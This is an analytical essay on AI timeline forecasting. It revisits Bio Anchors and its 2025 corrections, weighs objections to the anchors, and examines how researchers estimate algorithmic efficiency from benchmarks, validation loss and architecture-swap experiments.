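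Longer training runs probably account for most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in training compute at 4.8× a year and growth in run length at 1.4×. If runs had not lengthened, compute would have grown 3.4× a year. Alexander says his 3.6× includes run length, but it is much closer to 3.4× than to 4.8×. The 5× figure describes past growth better, but the lower one may be safer for a long extrapolation because Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely.

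### How the successor model got to 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's post, those numbers alone move full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

The new threshold is based on Crox's estimate that the best systems of late 2024 were trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, so the new threshold is 10²⁷ × 10^5.3, or about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

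The lower threshold alone moves the date from 2040 to 2032, a bigger change than the faster inputs produce. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. Crox's "around 2030" is the average after allowing for slowdowns and for a range of scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

The two corrections rest on different evidence. Ho and colleagues measured efficiency by how well models predict text, so the move to 2034 needs no task benchmark. For the 2.5%, Crox drew on interviews with AI researchers and on METR's tests, including RE-Bench. Crox calls this second change the more debatable one and warns that a starting value of 0.25% or 15% would shift the predictions substantially. METR's benchmarks therefore still affect the forecast through the threshold, as they do in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

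### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in 2021 because he didn't believe that facts about brains could show much about what AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had tried the approach in 1990 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Alexander thinks Moravec went wrong by confusing the compute needed to run a mind with the much larger amount needed to train one. Cotra separated the two, but her training estimates could still be wrong.

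Yudkowsky also expected a change of paradigm that no efficiency multiplier could represent, much as nobody could build an airplane in 1900 at any price, yet by 1920 it was routine. If the methods of 2020 could never produce transformative AI, R is infinite and the formula gives no date. If the existing approach did need until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for a faster one. He therefore expected AI before 2050 in either case.

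The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it does, compute eventually becomes cheap enough for almost any anchor. He also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers.

A newer, more technical objection concerns the starting point of the whole calculation, so I think it is more damaging than the previous two.

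In a comment that Alexander reposted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph examined how Cotra estimated AI's efficiency relative to the brain. She compared human technology with nature in other fields, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and concluded that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but if efficiency grows 3× a year, it improves by 9.5 orders of magnitude in 20 years. An estimate of R that barely depends on the date therefore can't be a good estimate of what 2020 methods in particular required.

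### A partial defence, and a reply to it

Alexander defends most of the report. He says progress since 2020 has come from bigger data centres and from improvements that forecasters can express as a multiple of compute. He sees only one interesting break in the trends since then, the arrival of reasoning models in about 2024, and thinks it was too small to count as Yudkowsky's new paradigm. He thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two rough guesses. Some of the strange anchors are high and others low, so they roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

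A reply to Alexander later that month rejected nearly all of this. It argued that rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of about two, because five such errors usually combine to a factor of less than five, but not when a guess has no connection to the answer. The evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, and the reply took this as a sign that the method behind the other anchors was unreliable too. It added that if an economist's forecast included both the Second Coming and the arrival of generous aliens, nobody would trust the middle of the range just because the extremes cancelled. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, from April 2020, had already focused its criticism on the report's "ecumenical" approach.

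The reply also argued that reasoning models are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they improved AI without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. One commenter answered that this was a one-off gain worth perhaps two years, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Forecasters can add such a gain to A afterwards, but Cotra could not have done so in 2020.

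The reply is more convincing on the anchors. The fact that they cancel out in the average doesn't show that the average is right. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are 7 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take almost 7 years to cover even at growth of 10.7× a year, and more than 12 years at 3.6×. Crox's result also shows how much difference a lower threshold can make.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, offered a more modest defence in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if even generous assumptions about the compute requirement give a date for transformative AI this century, people should take that possibility seriously. Nothing since 2020 has counted against using the report as a bound. But a bound is little help to someone who wants to know whether to expect transformative AI in 2030 or 2045.

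### Does the corrected model count as a success?

Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two parameters brings a 2020 model into line with present opinion, but agreement with opinion is a weak test. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say that 2030 is right or even that 2050 was wrong. Many of today's forecasters also rely on the same compute data and METR results as Crox, so they would tend to agree with Crox whether or not the threshold is sound.

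The corrections also came after the fact, and a model with this many adjustable parameters can produce a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, recalls changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the method could yield 2030 or 2050 equally well, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still play a central role.

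A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected something similar of the original report: if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else to keep the date respectable. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes, none of them simply a faster efficiency rate. Alexander replied to the commenter that Cotra had little freedom on this parameter because hardly any other data existed, and that rounding up Hernandez and Brown's figure would still have given too late a date. Crox's figures partly support him. With physical compute growing about 1.9× a year, as in Davidson's settings, and efficiency growing 1.7× a year, crossing 12 orders of magnitude would take until about 2044.

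Cotra could have admitted more uncertainty in 2020. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that she had used single fixed values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic requirements, where ranges would have been better. He expected faster algorithmic progress and arrived at a median of 2030 or earlier. His correction deserves more credit than one made in 2025, because he made it before most of the data came in.

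People can soon check the predictions in Crox's version. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. In the aggressive scenario, full automation arrives by the end of 2026, so little time remains for it to come true. Scoring any of these predictions will require measuring what share of AI research tasks AI can do.

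## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from benchmark scores

Cotra's largest error was in the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the input that nobody can measure directly. Researchers mostly infer it from released models. For each model, they need an estimate of its training compute, its release date and some measure of what it can do.

Anson Ho collected the results for Epoch AI's essay on software progress and found error bars from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho was the lead author of two of the collected papers and criticizes both fairly harshly.

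### Two ways to infer efficiency from released models

The simpler method is to look for later models that match an old result with less compute. A researcher picks a narrow band of scores, then finds the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line fitted to these models' training compute against their release dates gives the rate of efficiency growth. If the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the most efficient one two years later took 10²³, efficiency grew 10× a year.

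This method requires very few assumptions, but each line usually passes through only a few models, so one unusual release can badly skew it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. That would imply a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or a gain of 5¹² (about 240 million) in a year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than the best available methods required.

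The other method fits one statistical model to all the data, relating performance to compute and time. If later models do better than their compute alone would predict, the researcher attributes the difference to efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this method to text-prediction loss in 2024. They assumed that parameters and training data both become more productive at a steady exponential rate, and estimated that efficiency had grown about 3× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×. Their data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the initial text-prediction stage, so the estimate describes an earlier period of AI development.

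A statistical model can use many more data points than a line through a few record-setting results. But its estimate depends on the equation, and a wrong equation can give an estimate that looks precise but is wrong.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Both methods need a measure of performance that stays useful for years, and few benchmarks do. Early models score near zero, and a year or two later the best ones score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Their equation is

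score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope α. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If several models score around 90% on one test and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and the gap indicates by how much. The researchers can then compare a model tested only on the easier benchmark with one tested only on the harder. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores for 179 models, excluding any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they set both with WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On this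 scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation with different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 apart on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI refits it as new results come in. In November 2026, it switched to a Bayesian version of the fit to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

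In an example from Epoch AI's description of the method, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. So moving from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who looked only at ARC-AGI would think progress had been much more dramatic.

Neither version of the scale uses release dates or training compute, so any relationship later found with them is not built into the scale. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions. Ten points near the top may not be the same improvement as ten points near the bottom, but efficiency estimates have to treat them as equal.

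### From capability to efficiency

To get from the scale to a rate of efficiency growth, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. The first step is to estimate k from families of models that one developer trained in several sizes with the same recipe, so that only compute differs. Three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

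With k fixed, they can calculate b for every model that has a compute estimate. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Matching one year's improvement through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so their main estimate is that efficiency grows 6× a year.

The exponential makes this figure very sensitive to k. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×. The authors are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the possible values range from 1× to 50×.

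They also tried several other approaches. Aaron Scher used the matching method in a separate 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong, and Epoch AI's essay gives the results.

| Estimate | Method | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model of text-prediction loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main | k from three model families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
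| Same paper | Same k, models with the highest b for their date | 9× | 3–40× |
| Same paper | k from all models, ignoring dates | 2.7–3.5× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Same paper | Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| Same paper | Matching old scores with less compute | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | Matching old scores with less compute | 16× | 2–200× (around an overall guess of 20×) |

The gap between 3× and 20× in the middle of the table comes from two regressions on the same capability scale. The regression that ignores dates gives a k of 0.22, because it attributes to compute every improvement in methods that coincided with a larger training run. When dates are included, k falls to about 0.12, and most of those gains are attributed to efficiency instead. Developers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs over the same years, so the two effects are very hard to separate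 in the data.

The matching method has a different weakness, sensitivity to the capability range chosen. It gives a 300-fold reduction in compute per year for models between 1.3 and 1.6 on the capability scale, but a 10-fold reduction for models between 1.4 and 1.7. That shift of 0.1 units is about two months of progress at the frontier. One of Scher's score thresholds gives a reduction of roughly 30,000× a year. The medians of 10× and 16× are more believable than the extremes, but they aren't strong evidence when the estimates vary this much.

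### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's 16× figure measures *catch-up progress*, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. This is useful for estimating how soon a small group could train its own version of a dangerous model. Forecasting when anyone will first reach an ability that no model has yet requires an estimate of *frontier progress* instead, which is how much improved methods add to what the leading developers can achieve with their largest training runs. The two can differ a lot.

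Catch-up is probably the faster of the two. Developers who follow know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30×. But DistilBERT depended on BERT, and the 3% excludes BERT's own training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't let a developer at the frontier get a new ability from the same compute.

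For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues left the distilled models they could identify out of their main estimate. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably remain. Their effect may be small, since including the known ones lowers the estimate only from 6× to 5×.

Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how older methods would have performed at today's scale. Testing this directly would mean training a model with GPT-4's methods and ten times its compute, which nobody outside the leading developers is likely to do. The main method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper instead estimates it by assuming that Meta's k applies to every developer. The paper's 6× estimate tracks the most capable models, so it is more relevant to timelines than the 9× estimate, which tracks the models that performed best for their compute, including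 small ones.

Using the wrong measure would move a forecast by a year or two. Alexander's threshold was 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If training compute grows 5× a year, reaching it takes 8.1 years if efficiency grows 6× a year and 6.3 years if it grows 16×.

### The circularity

All but one of the estimates in the table use benchmark scores, which is a problem for anyone who looks at inputs because they doubt the benchmarks.

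A developer might spend a year training on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. Its new model might then match the benchmark scores of a year-old model that used 10 times as much compute, but on other work match only a year-old model that used 3 times as much. The true efficiency gain would be 3×, but a researcher working from the scores would record 10×. If training compute grows 5× a year, effective compute would then appear to grow 50× a year instead of 15×. If this continued for three years, a forecast based on the scores would overstate effective compute by a factor of 37.

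A forecaster could not use the 50× figure to support METR's time horizon if the same kind of training had also raised models' results on METR's tasks.

A small amount of inflation can cause an error of this size. With a k of 0.168, an extra 0.2 units a year would turn 3× into 10×. Those 0.2 units are about 5 ECI points, or a little over a third of the frontier's yearly rise in the *Rosetta Stone* data.

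The same problem affects the apparent acceleration in 2024. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. METR's trend also became steeper around then. The forum post that compared the ECI to IQ argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they are built to test, so a shared measurement artefact could explain both changes. Efficiency estimates can't show whether the acceleration is real. Unless growth in training compute also sped up, the calculation attributes all of the extra 8 points a year to better methods, even if they are an artefact. With the paper's k, that multiplies the yearly efficiency gain by about seven.

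Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of benchmark gaming. They counted a benchmark as a target if at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared models' capabilities on nine targets and ten other benchmarks. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the targets, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size (the average p-value was 0.22).

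This is some evidence that developers were not tuning heavily to the tests they advertise. However, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, so the comparison could miss an error large enough to matter. It also compares benchmarks only with other benchmarks. If developers train on every sort of task that a program can grade, scores may rise in both groups, and the comparison will not detect the effect.

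#### Do models generalise?

In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho argues that benchmark-focused training should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. A model that learns to solve competition problems usually gets better at other mathematics too, and when it does, the higher score reflects a real gain.

Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.68 between those in the same category. If developers were mostly raising scores one test at a time, the rankings should agree less than this.

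Correlations between tests can't show how far the gains extend beyond tests. In Hong's trial on Epoch AI's own work, the two models with the highest ECI scores both fell short of what the organisation expects of an employee. Partial generalisation is also consistent with the example above, in which the model's true efficiency gain was 3×. The dispute is about how much of a measured 10× gain carries over beyond tests, and Ho admits having no precise answer.

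#### Validation loss as a partial escape

Researchers can avoid task benchmarks by measuring efficiency with validation loss, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did. Developers gain little from making a model look good at predicting a particular set of held-out text, so their 3× estimate should be mostly free of the inflation in the example.

The gap between this 3× and the 6× to 20× from benchmarks reflects differences in the years and improvements covered, as well as benchmark error. Loss on ordinary text does not reflect most of what post-training adds, or what a developer gains by choosing training data for useful tasks over typical web pages, so some of the gap is probably real progress.

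Estimates based on loss also disagree with each other. The 2024 paper's rate implies a gain of about 22,000× over a decade, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found only about 7.9× when it compared old and new methods in very small training runs.

### Unequal laboratories

The 2024 paper also has a problem unrelated to benchmarks. Its equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university.

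This would be harmless if developers chose the size of their training runs at random. In practice they choose after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. To show what follows, Whitfill reduces the problem to training data alone:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − g × year

β is how much additional data helps and g is how much a later date helps. Progress in efficiency is g/β, the growth in data that would do as much good as a year of better methods.

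If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more data, while the leaders use less, models trained on a lot of data will perform hardly better than the rest. The regression will then underestimate the effect of data, making β too small and g/β too large. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, β will be too large and estimated progress too slow. Both patterns are plausible, and Whitfill doesn't claim to know which one dominates.

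The bias could be large. Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated growth at 93% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was −0.5, and at 16.5% when it was +0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

One comparison suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and so avoid this bias, put β at around 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast on a log scale. If that correction applied in full, the headline figure of 3× a year would fall to about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues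 attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Ho nevertheless describes the criticism in Epoch AI's essay as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The *Rosetta Stone* paper addresses part of this problem by estimating k within a model family, where the developer and the methods stay the same, so differences between developers can't distort it. The drawback is that k then comes from twelve models by one company. Whitfill suggests that researchers could also run experiments that assign the compute or the algorithm at random, or look for something that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods.

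### Missing data on post-training

None of the estimates accounts for post-training properly. The 2024 paper excludes it, so its 3× estimate misses any improvement at that stage. The benchmark-based estimates include the benefits of post-training, because researchers test the finished models, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. This can overstate efficiency gains. If a model uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 10²⁵ for post-training, and matches an older model that used 6 × 10²⁵, the gain is 3×, but a researcher who knows only about the pre-training compute will record 6×.

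The error is likely to be largest for reasoning models, whose developers rarely publish post-training figures. Even pre-training compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a comment on Epoch AI's announcement of the ECI. Those are often the models at the frontier. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include, so some of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from this extra compute.

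The available figures for post-training aren't enough to establish a growth rate. Epoch AI's essay lists a 2023 estimate that individual techniques usually give gains of 5× to 30×, and a later one that early reasoning models gained about 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks, but these are one-off gains. The only annual figure is an informal 3× from Anthropic, which the company did not explain.

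### Ho's best guess

Despite all this, Ho thinks that growth of several times a year is fairly well supported, because different approaches keep producing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The rate at which MMLU scores rose with compute among older GPT models implies that efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cites a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× derived from the falling prices of open models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate is also about 3×.

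The estimates agree, but this is less impressive than it looks because several of them depend on benchmark scores, and inflated scores would raise all of those together. The higher estimates also imply strangely large gains. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in algorithms alone could explain a gain that large, and suspects that much of it comes from better data and the growth of training runs.

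Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, is that efficiency grows about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is higher than the estimates from most of the simple comparisons, partly to allow for post-training. Ho describes it as a judgement that could change from one day to the next.

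## Experiments on whether efficiency gains depend on compute

One set of experiments is the main reason Ho suspects that the growth of training runs explains much of the measured efficiency gain. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained old and new kinds of model on the same text and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same validation loss. They used no task benchmark, so the disputes about test scores don't affect their results. They published a first version in November 2025 and a revision a year later, with somewhat different numbers.

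The experiments were meant to explain the 22,000× gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. If a long series of inventions produced that gain, putting the old methods back into a modern model should make it thousands of times less efficient.

### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

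| Modern component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adjusts the parameters during training | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05× |

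These gains are small, and they don't multiply when combined. When the researchers reverted four components together to approximate an early Transformer, the individual results implied a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33×. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Multiplying the published gains of separate inventions will therefore tend to overstate progress.

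Another experiment compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. LSTMs were the usual choice for language before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7× less. That left almost all of the 22,000× gain unexplained.

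### A lead that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues based their proposed explanation on repeating the comparison at different model sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. The loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell as a power law for both, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On a log scale these are straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between them keeps growing.

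The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which it reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29× at a loss of 4.4, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁶. Its design was the same at both points, and only the size of the training run changed. The first version of the paper gave 6.3× and 26×, and most of the commentary uses those figures.

Their other scale-dependent gain comes from dividing compute better between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found a better rule, named after their model Chinchilla, which increases parameters and data at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published scaling laws instead of training models to measure it.

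The total gain over an LSTM is 3,360× when extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023. Switching to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, together 88% of the total on a log scale. Everything else contributes a factor of only about 2.6. Efficiency grew about 2.1× a year on average from 2012 to 2023. In the first version, the total gain was 6,930× and the annual growth 2.23× for the same period, and the total gain exceeded 20,000× by 2025, at around 10²³ FLOP.

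Progress was less even than the average suggests. At 2017 levels of compute, the Transformer's advantage was already about 77×, and that gain came more or less at once. The advantage then grew to 3,360× over the next six years, or 1.9× a year, mostly because the same invention was used in larger training runs.

### Two trends or one

Suppose the efficiency gain grows as a power of the compute that developers spend on the newer method:

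A ∝ C^s

Between the two measured points, compute rises by a factor of about 30 and efficiency by a factor of 3.7, so s, the exponent relating efficiency to compute, is about 0.38. The exponents of the two loss curves give almost the same value (0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39). If compute grows 5× a year, measured efficiency grows 5^0.38, or nearly 1.9×, even with no new algorithms. On a log scale, that is more than half of the 3× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed to progress over time.

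Effective compute, A × C, then grows as C^1.38, and only genuinely new methods add to that. The rise in efficiency is partly a delayed effect of the rise in compute, so steady growth in both doesn't give a forecaster two independent trends. If compute growth fell to 2× a year, the efficiency gain from compute growth would fall from 1.9× to 1.3× a year.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) illustrates the difference with figures from the paper's first version. Between 2017 and 2025, the efficiency gain was 21,400× (3.5× a year) along the actual path of growing compute, but 155× (1.9× a year) with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155× came from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

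Forethought points out that if each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, the methods available at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP may be better or worse than any in the historical record. In that case, past rates of efficiency growth are a weaker guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower than they suggest.

### The rate depends on the reference method

Gundlach and colleagues' other main result is that the same models can show rapid efficiency growth or none, depending on the baseline. Suppose a series of ever-larger Transformers all use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, and that this always halves the compute an ordinary Transformer would need. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, according to the paper's first version, but stays constant at 2× when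 measured against an ordinary Transformer.

The choice of reference architecture does no harm as long as the forecaster takes both the growth rate and the exponent from the same reference. With an ordinary modern Transformer as the reference, compute growth of 5× a year and an exponent of 0.093 lower the reducible part of the loss by 14% a year. With an LSTM as the reference, effective compute grows about 9.3× a year, but the exponent is 0.067, so the reduction is again 14%. Combining the LSTM's 9.3× with the Transformer's 0.093 gives 19%, because it counts the Transformer's steeper slope twice.

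The corrected versions of Bio Anchors may contain some of this error. Their compute requirement assumes the methods of 2020, which already included Transformers. But the 3× annual efficiency gain comes from models released since 2012, some of which predate Transformers. If part of that gain is Transformers' widening lead over LSTMs, it shouldn't lower a requirement that already assumes Transformers. The Chinchilla gain should still count, because it came in 2022.

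### How far the experiment can be trusted

The evidence comes entirely from very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type released in 2017, and the extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP covers about five orders of magnitude. In its essay, Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that gains might depend on scale in some ranges of compute but not in others. For example, two lines that diverge between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP could run parallel at higher compute.

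The total is also very sensitive to the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between them by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the 2023 total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.8× to 2.6× a year averaged over 11 years. That range excludes measurement error. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

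The LSTM could also be a weak baseline, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Older recipes recommended dropout, but Gundlach and colleagues found that turning it off lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's scaling curve, the same improvement would take roughly eight times the compute, which is more than the Transformer's entire advantage measured at 10¹⁵ FLOP. A two-layer LSTM scaled worse in their tests, but if one setting matters this much, better settings at larger sizes could plausibly change the slope. However, an earlier study of speech models, which they cite, also found steeper scaling for Transformers.

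A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raised a different objection, that the post-2018 data behind the 3× estimate include many models of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should therefore show no progress. This is right in principle, but the commenter conceded that compute and release date rise together so closely in these data that the results are very noisy, so the regression might not detect a lack of progress.

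Other work suggests that the paper understates the role of scale. The paper treats mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the gain grows with compute. It predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its parameters for each token. The researchers fitted their scaling law only to configurations with gains below 6×, and it correctly predicted the larger gains they had held back. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in their benchmark-based estimate may also depend on scale. They assumed otherwise only because they lacked the data to test it.

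None of these experiments covers post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend strongly on scale, because training can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds at a task, and small models rarely do. It acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence for this. Nobody has yet produced a curve for reinforcement learning like the one for Transformers and LSTMs.

The finding that the gap widens seems more secure than any particular total, and the 3,360× figure shouldn't be relied on for much. Even a modest difference in slope makes measured efficiency depend on compute, and the difference here is far larger than the uncertainty in the fits.

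### Better data as the main source of progress

The experiment could not detect gains from better data because every model trained on the same web text. Comparing loss across datasets is hard, since a model trained on textbooks may predict forum posts badly and still be more useful.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that these missing gains account for most algorithmic progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He writes that their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but that matching Qwen3's performance with Llama 2's data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, and Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions. He also cites the revenue of two training-data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1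 billion each.

Millidge offers this as an impression from working in the field and says he has no detailed evidence. He proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, well below the 44× that multiplying the two factors would give.

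This supports Millidge on the direction, at least for small models, but the result depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and program code, did worse than an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because multiple-choice questions in ordinary English test little of what the Pile adds. A coding benchmark might have reversed the order. Millidge describes modern data as aligned with the skills developers measure, and suspects that Llama 2 still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than newer models do.

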